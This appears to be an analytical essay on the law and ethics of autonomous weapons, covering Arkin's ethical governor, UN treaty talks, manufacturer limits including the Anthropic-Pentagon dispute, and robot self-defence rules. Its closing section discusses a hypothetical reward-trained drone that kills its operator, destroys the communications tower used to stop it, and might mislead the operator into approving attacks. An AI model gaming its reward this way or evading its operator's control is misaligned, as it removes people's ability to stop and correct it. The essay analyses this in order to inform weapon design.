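Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to put the laws of war into the software of autonomous weapons. With funding from the US Army, he designed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. He published the design in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

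The governor works with two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and the mission. The governor allows the robot to fire only if

no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation requires the attack.

The second condition matters because a robot with only prohibitions could attack anything its programmers had forgotten to forbid. Under Arkin's rule, the robot may not attack a target that nobody has thought about. This default is roughly the opposite of Asimov's inaction clause, which requires a robot to act when a human would otherwise come to harm.

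In the farmyard example, the obligation comes from an order to destroy launchers. Prohibitions on attacking near a hospital or leaving the assigned area would not apply. The governor would then estimate the damage that different weapons and firing positions might cause to the house, and look for a combination that destroys the launcher with acceptable harm to civilians. If it found none, it would hold fire. People have to supply a number for the launcher's military value before the governor can make this comparison, so it applies the value they choose and does not work out the missing k in the proportionality rule itself.

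One of Arkin's simulated tests was based on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, when an American drone photographed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. US forces did not attack because the fighters were in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor stopped the attack because a prohibition applied, even though the group was otherwise a legitimate target. This was a favourable case for the governor because a map can show where a cemetery is. A prohibition that depends on who is inside a farmhouse would be harder to apply, since a map doesn't show that.

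Aircraft already carry monitors with a similar structure. Hobbs and Li describe one, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American F-16 fighters. While the pilot flies, a separate program checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If it is, the program takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system entered service in 2014 and had saved 13 pilots by 2023.

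The designers gave this system the ranked requirements "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which look a little like Asimov's. Preventing collisions comes last, even though the system was built for it. The system waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it doesn't disrupt the mission. The ranking works because the aircraft can measure its height, speed and direction and compare them with a map of the terrain, whereas a monitor for weapons would have to work out somebody's intentions.

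### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

Arkin argues that a robot doesn't have to be perfect to improve on soldiers. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or destroying their property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

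A robot wouldn't be angry about a friend's death or frightened by a car approaching a checkpoint. It could also wait longer than a soldier before firing at the car, since losing a robot is better than killing a family. It might have better sensors, combine information from many sources and record what everyone did, including the soldiers beside it. Arkin supported a moratorium on the use of such robots until they could at least match soldiers' conduct, but opposed a permanent ban that would rule out a possible way of saving civilians.

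The survey shows that soldiers break the rules, but it doesn't show that robots would break them less often. To find out, researchers would have to compare soldiers and machines in similar situations, including confusing ones. They would also have to count errors differently, because a fault in a program can recur in every drone that runs it, while one soldier's panic affects one checkpoint.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, disputes that software can meet the legal standard. He argues that a robot may be able to detect that something is a person but not that the person is a civilian, partly because the law doesn't define a civilian in terms a computer can use. A soldier can use common sense about what people are doing and why. Sharkey also argues that proportionality is a matter of judgement and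 experience, with no objective measure, and he asks who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing.

People have trouble with these judgements too, as Arkin could reply, but a court-martial can ask an officer to explain the decision and punish the officer if it was reckless. With an autonomous weapon, investigators may have to divide the blame among a commander who chose the area, an engineer who set a threshold and a company that supplied the training data, and each could honestly say that someone else chose the target.

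Sharkey also dislikes words such as "ethical" for a program that checks constraints, because they suggest moral understanding that the machine doesn't have. Hobbs and Li, writing from inside the US military, share some of this worry. They argue that attributing ethical behaviour to AI creates unrealistic expectations, and that people should aim to use AI ethically instead of trying to build AI that has ethics.

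The ICRC objects to some autonomous weapons because it considers them too unpredictable for people to properly foresee or control their effects. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, as saying that regulation is urgent now that AI agents have been shown to exceed their authority. The ICRC also has a moral objection. According to Qubit, Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, told the Guardian that machines targeting human beings is a line that nobody should cross. She added that this doesn't mean banning every autonomous weapon.

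Better technology would address only some of these objections. If tests showed that a robot distinguished civilians from combatants more reliably than soldiers did, Arkin's condition for ending a moratorium would be met and Sharkey's point about sensors would be much weaker. The ICRC's moral objection would remain, because it concerns who makes the decision to kill rather than how often the decision is wrong.

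### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

In 2023 the members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to work out "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That last phrase let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that didn't work on the same draft. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session.

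The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. Unlike a remotely piloted drone, the farmyard drone fits this description. By September 2025, 42 countries had already said the draft was good enough to begin negotiations.

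The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the fact that the report still describes the weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply.

Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, while earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The removal of predictability matters a great deal because one of the two bans the ICRC wants is on unpredictable weapons.

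The surviving words about human control may also commit governments to less than they seem to. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

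On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution calling for talks on rules for autonomous weapons, according to Excélsior. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. All the Assembly's members sit on the committee, which discusses disarmament before a resolution goes to the full Assembly. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes as calculated ambiguity.

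The vote couldn't settle the matter because the Assembly can't bind governments to a treaty they refuse to join. The decision campaigners were waiting for came at the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which finished early on 21 November. In October, the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted an agreement within a year.

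The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The group may recommend a binding protocol but has no mandate to negotiate one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the result as a missed opportunity. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, complaining of "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

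Nakamitsu's description is fair relative to the old mandate, since governments have moved from collecting elements to drafting an instrument. But the countries that weakened the September report will have the same power over the next text. Supporters could agree on stricter rules by negotiating outside the Convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out, as they did with the mine ban.

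### Limits set by manufacturers

Companies can refuse to supply a weapon even when the law allows it. Hobbs and Li recall that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, after its employees protested that their work might contribute to automated warfare.

In October 2022, six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponize their mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans when possible. They argued that arming robots that people meet at work or at home would create new dangers and damage public trust in all such robots. The letter didn't oppose the existing military technology and weapons that governments use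 to defend themselves and enforce the law.

The pledge binds only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American company that showed a robot dog with a rifle in 2021, did not sign. A signatory also loses much of its control over a robot once it has sold it. In 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle during a military exercise with Cambodia, and the machine looked like one made by Unitree, which had signed the pledge. A buyer can attach a gun without the manufacturer's help, so the pledge works best for companies that sell to few customers or can disable a robot remotely.

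The maker of a language model has more influence over its use, because customers depend on the maker for access and updates. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a dispute over this influence. Anthropic was one of four AI companies that had signed contracts with the Defense Department in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million.

Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic asked for two exceptions during contract negotiations. It didn't want the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company said current models were not "reliable enough" for such weapons and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It based its objection to surveillance on fundamental rights. More reliable models might therefore remove Anthropic's stated objection to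 autonomous weapons, but not its objection to surveillance.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It argues that elected governments and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own prohibitions. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work.

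Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two parts of the government's evidence: researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. Under the law, it didn't matter whether Anthropic meant any harm, though the dissenting judge disagreed on this point.

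Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms ban using its software to manage battles or develop weapons,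 which is considerably broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, whoever holds Michael's office is one of the three officials who review an autonomous weapon before its development.

A commander can't plan around a tool that may refuse halfway through an operation, and a company that knows its model makes mistakes has good reason not to let it fire weapons. But a contract is a weak way to enforce a rule about killing. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed terms for its classified systems with eight other technology companies, including Google, which had left Project Maven. If the Pentagon can avoid one supplier's limits by changing suppliers, those limits mostly just keep that supplier from taking part.

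### Absolute bans and case-by-case judgement

Humanitarian law already contains some absolute prohibitions like Asimov's. An army may never deliberately attack civilians who are taking no part in the fighting or kill a soldier who has surrendered. The proportionality rule, by contrast, permits an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if the military advantage is great enough. Both kinds of rule apply to the farmyard strike. The army could never aim at the family, but the launcher might be important enough to justify endangering them.

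According to Excélsior, the ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately foresee or control, and those designed or used to attack human beings directly. The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons without banning them.

The ban on targeting people is the closest thing to a First Law in the current debate, but it is much narrower because it restricts who can select a human target and doesn't forbid all harm to people. The farmyard drone could still destroy an occupied launcher and kill its crew, because its target would be the vehicle. People could also still attack other people with weapons they control themselves.

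This narrower rule avoids the hardest part of distinction, because a drone that may never select a person doesn't have to work out whether the man with the metal tube is a soldier. The drone still has to tell launchers from lorries. The rule wouldn't make proportionality any easier to judge, because the commander would still have to consider the family in the house.

Arkin's argument counts against such a ban. Suppose a sniper is shooting at a crowd, radio contact has failed and an armed drone is the only thing in range. A ban would forbid the drone to select him as a target, and people it might have saved would die. Case-by-case judgement could allow the shot. But the drone would have to identify the sniper correctly, and a government that permits this case has to build and deploy machines that can select people as targets. Those machines would also be available in less clear-cut cases.

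Compliance with an absolute rule is also hard to check. Blinding lasers can be recognised from their hardware, which helped governments to ban them. But a drone that hunts vehicles and one that hunts people could have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and differ only in the list of targets in their software. A technician could change that list within hours of an inspector approving the drone.

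## Should a military robot defend itself?

A military robot can often protect itself without hurting anyone, for instance by flying home when it loses its radio signal. If it uses force, it could kill somebody to save a machine. Asimov's Third Law never permits this, because it ranks below the First. Armies have to decide how much force is justified to protect an unmanned machine.

### Arkin's case for expendable robots

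In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin argues that robots could behave better in battle than soldiers. The first of his six reasons is that an armed robot doesn't need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", and a commander can sacrifice it, so it has no reason to fire when it is unsure of a target. The blog lemonodor (2008) quoted an earlier version of the argument.

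On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin cites the disaster to support a different reason, that people under stress may ignore information that contradicts what they expect. But it also fits his first reason. The captain had only minutes to decide, and waiting until he was certain would have risked his crew, whereas he could have waited if the ship had been uncrewed.

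A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a car is speeding towards a checkpoint, and p is the probability that it contains a bomb. Let L be the loss at the checkpoint if the guards wait and there is a bomb, and C the loss if they fire and the car contains only a family. If firing always stops the car, it has the lower expected loss when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

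p > C / (C + L).

With four people in the car, and each life counting as 1, C is 4.

| What the guards risk by waiting | L | Firing has the lower expected loss when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Four soldiers | 4 | 50% |
| A robot worth a hundredth of a life | 0.01 | 99.8% |
| A robot that its commander values as much as a life | 1 | 80% |
| The cheap robot, with four soldiers behind it | 4.01 | 49.9% |

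These percentages are not legal thresholds. They compare the first two rows of Arkin's argument with two cases that weaken it.

Commanders may value a machine highly. Arkin expects them to sacrifice robots "without reservation", which is plausible for a small wheeled robot but less so for a surveillance aircraft that costs more than $100 million. Speedy's manufacturer strengthened his Third Law because he was expensive. A commander may also care about finishing the machine's mission or protecting what it carries, such as secret radio equipment or photographs of enemy positions.

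Arkin's argument is also weaker when robots guard people, as they often do. A robot at a checkpoint with soldiers behind it has almost as much reason to fire early as the soldiers would. The argument therefore works best when robots replace soldiers at dangerous posts instead of joining them there. A designer could preserve part of the benefit by programming the robot to consider the people it protects, but never its own value, when it decides whether to fire.

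Expendable robots might also reduce revenge. In the survey of American troops that Arkin cites, losing a member of the team was linked to more ethical violations. If robots were destroyed in place of some soldiers, the others would have fewer deaths to avenge, though neither the survey nor Arkin's simulations tested this.

### Protecting the machine without force

Most self-protection in military robots is passive. A drone that detects a missile can turn away or release flares to divert it. This rarely endangers anyone, although a drone that swerves in busy airspace could hit another aircraft.

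Many drones also respond to a lost signal by circling until contact returns or by following a preset route home, which Murphy and Woods wanted more robots to do. An enemy can try to exploit this. In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's radio link and fed it false navigation signals so that it landed there instead of at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

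Anti-tamper measures make it harder to take over a captured machine or read its data. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires them in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. These measures also protect people, since somebody who takes control of an armed drone could fire its weapons.

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one of them struck its propeller. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The drone's operators gave up the aircraft but protected its data. They brought the damaged drone down in the sea, and American officials said they had erased its sensitive software remotely. Neither side fired. Shooting at a fighter to defend an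 uncrewed drone could have killed the fighter's pilot and started a battle between two nuclear powers.

A military robot can protect its data without hurting anyone by erasing its memory chip, but some methods use force. A hidden charge that explodes when someone picks up a crashed drone, for example, can kill a child. International law restricts such booby traps, whatever secrets they protect.

### Self-defence with nobody aboard

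During a war, an army may attack enemy forces first, so an armed drone doesn't need a special right of self-defence to fire at an enemy aircraft. Self-defence matters more in encounters between countries that are not at war, such as the one over the Black Sea.

Force used in self-defence must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it doesn't go beyond what is needed to stop it. This differs from the proportionality rule that protects civilians, because deaths among enemy soldiers can also make an act of self-defence excessive.

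Suppose a missile is flying towards a surveillance drone. Shooting down the missile harms nobody and may be the only way to save the drone, so it easily meets both conditions. Bombing the launcher would kill its crew without stopping the missile. After the drone has been destroyed, a strike on the launcher is necessary only if it would prevent further attacks.

President Trump faced that last situation in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then cancelled them. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". American news organisations reported that the United States attacked Iranian military computers instead.

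The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in 2003. A mine had badly damaged an American warship in the Gulf in 1988, and the United States had responded by destroying Iranian oil platforms and attacking Iranian ships. The court found this response disproportionate, noting that the warship had not sunk and nobody had died. It also found that the United States had not proved who laid the mine, so the judgment doesn't settle what a country may do when it knows who destroyed its drone. The court did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence.

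Whether an aircraft has a crew can also affect whether it is attacked. An Iranian commander said his forces could have hit a crewed American aircraft flying near the Global Hawk in 2019, but chose the drone. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which players retaliated less strongly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. So unmanned machines may make small attacks more common but less likely to lead to war. A government that never defends its drones will probably lose more of them, but that may be acceptable if it avoids a war.

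### Property or part of a force

The standing rules of engagement for American forces, whose public part dates from 2005, give commanders the right and duty to defend their units against a hostile act or a clear intention to commit one. Commanders may also defend other American forces nearby. American rules for guarding property are stricter, and generally allow deadly force only to protect property that is vital to national security or dangerous in the wrong hands.

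How troops may defend a drone depends on whether it counts as equipment or as part of the force. If a foreign crew tries to steal an unarmed drone boat and the guards treat it as ordinary property, they should not shoot the crew. If the boat counts as part of the force, ramming it could be a hostile act that allows a nearby warship to fire. The public rules do not specify whether a machine with no crew is a unit by itself.

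The United States has described its sea drones both as sovereign vessels and as property. When a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea in December 2016, the Pentagon called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel", a legal status it shares with warships. China returned it five days later. In August 2022, an Iranian ship began towing away an American drone boat in the Gulf. The US Navy called the boat government property and sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians let it go. Nobody fired in either case, so the wording made little practical difference.

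A better test would be who depends on the machine. If a drone is searching for mines ahead of a convoy, destroying it may lead to soldiers' deaths a few minutes later. Using force to protect the drone can therefore be a way of protecting the soldiers. Nobody's life depends in this way on a drone measuring sea temperatures, even if that drone costs more.

### A limited Third Law in American policy

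The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 makes it easier to approve weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. An autonomous weapon no longer needs senior review for this purpose if it meets three conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can step in to end an attack.
- It selects and attacks only "materiel targets".
- It defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels that are deployed on operations.

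*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) confirms that this exemption is new. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012. Under that version, the department needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle. The department can now do so without special approval, even with a system like Aegis, which the US Navy uses to shoot down aircraft and missiles.

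Scharre also points out that the exemption for crewed ships and bases covers only sudden or massed attacks, while the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. As written, the rules therefore exempt weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from senior review in more situations than weapons that defend crewed ships.

The exempt weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies before formal development and again before fielding. It is hard to tell how much difference skipping the senior review makes. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through that review. The review may still have mattered if it discouraged the armed services from proposing certain weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the exemption makes an armed robot dog easier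 to develop, as long as it targets equipment.

The provision resembles a limited version of Asimov's Third Law. Like that law, it puts the machine's survival below human orders, because the operator can end the attack. But it only permits self-defence, whereas Asimov's law requires it. The provision also covers weapons that defend other unmanned machines, so a gun on one boat could protect another.

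The restriction to materiel takes the place of the First Law but is much weaker, because it doesn't protect people inside the equipment being targeted. As Scharre explains, "materiel" is the American military's word for equipment, as opposed to people, and includes aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles. A Reaper with an exempt weapon could have targeted the Su-27 over the Black Sea, even if that killed the pilot, because the target would have been the aircraft. The same weapon would need senior review before it could target a sailor who climbed onto a drone boat with bolt cutters.

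A stricter version could limit the exemption to targets with nobody in them, such as missiles and other drones. A sensor can recognise many missiles by their size and speed. A small boat is harder to identify, because it might be full of explosives or carrying a family, and the weapon would have to hold fire unless an operator identified it. The machine might be lost as a result, but Arkin's argument depends on accepting that risk.

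Supervision may also fail during an attack, when it is most needed. The 2012 exemptions required people to be close to the weapon, which let them shut it off by hand if it malfunctioned. But the operator of an uncrewed boat may be hundreds of kilometres away and depend on a radio link, which an attacker will probably try to jam first.

The exemption may not last in its present form. In June, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the update is meant to account for AI's rapidly evolving abilities. A revision could easily limit the exemption to sudden or massed attacks, which the directive does not do now. Critics want much more. Human Rights Watch (2023)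 called the whole directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons.

### Expendable robots in Ukraine

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its soldiers in the Kharkiv region without sending in infantry. By the brigade's account, flying drones and a ground robot carrying explosives attacked first, and the robot blew itself up at the soldiers' shelter. When a second robot approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators held back the second robot, and drones guided the prisoners to Ukrainian lines.

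This partly supports Arkin. Accepting a surrender can be dangerous for infantry because it may be a trick, but here the Ukrainians risked only a robot by waiting. But people were controlling the machines, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an autonomous robot would have understood the sign.

An expendable robot can also be used to attack, as the first robot was. The attack required its destruction, so a robot with a strong Third Law would have been useless for the job. A commander who doesn't mind losing machines can wait longer before firing, but can also order assaults that would be too dangerous for soldiers. Arkin's argument covers the first possibility and doesn't establish which will be more common.

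Ukraine has also armed naval drones against aircraft, even though each boat costs far less than a fighter and Ukraine expects to lose many of them. The drones began as fast boats full of explosives that rammed Russian ships, and Russia sent helicopters and fighters to destroy them. In May 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that missiles from its Magura drone boats had shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters near the port of Novorossiysk. Russia and Ukraine were at war, so the aircraft were lawful targets whether or not they were attacking the boats. Armed boats can protect the rest of a group on its way to a target and make the group more dangerous to attack.

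### A drone that attacks its operator

A robot that doesn't care about its own survival may still attack people to protect its mission. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator, who sometimes refused it permission to attack. After its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

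The story spread quickly as an account of a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a test. He still considered the outcome plausible. The story is not evidence of how any drone has behaved, but we can check its reasoning with a few numbers.

Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator would forbid attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that kills the operator and attacks every site earns 100. A penalty of 50 for killing the operator reduces the second score to 50, so obeying becomes the better choice. But the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the tower, because the designer didn't think to penalize that. Russell's coffee robot has the same problem. If the designer added a penalty for destroying the tower, they would still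 have to look for the next loophole.

The story makes sense only if the drone can fire when it receives no message from the operator. If it needs new approval for every attack, and a separate lock on the weapon enforces this, it can't earn any points after destroying the tower at the start, so it has a reason to protect the link. Even with the lock, the drone might try to mislead the operator into approving an attack.

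Designers must decide whether a drone that loses contact with its operator may fire without approval. Requiring approval would let an enemy disarm the drone with a jammer, which armies want autonomous weapons partly to avoid. Without that requirement, the drone could attack people whom its operator would have spared. The answer could depend on the target. The drone could be allowed to shoot down an incoming missile, since nobody is inside, but it should need a person's approval before firing at a crewed aircraft, even if it may be destroyed while it waits.
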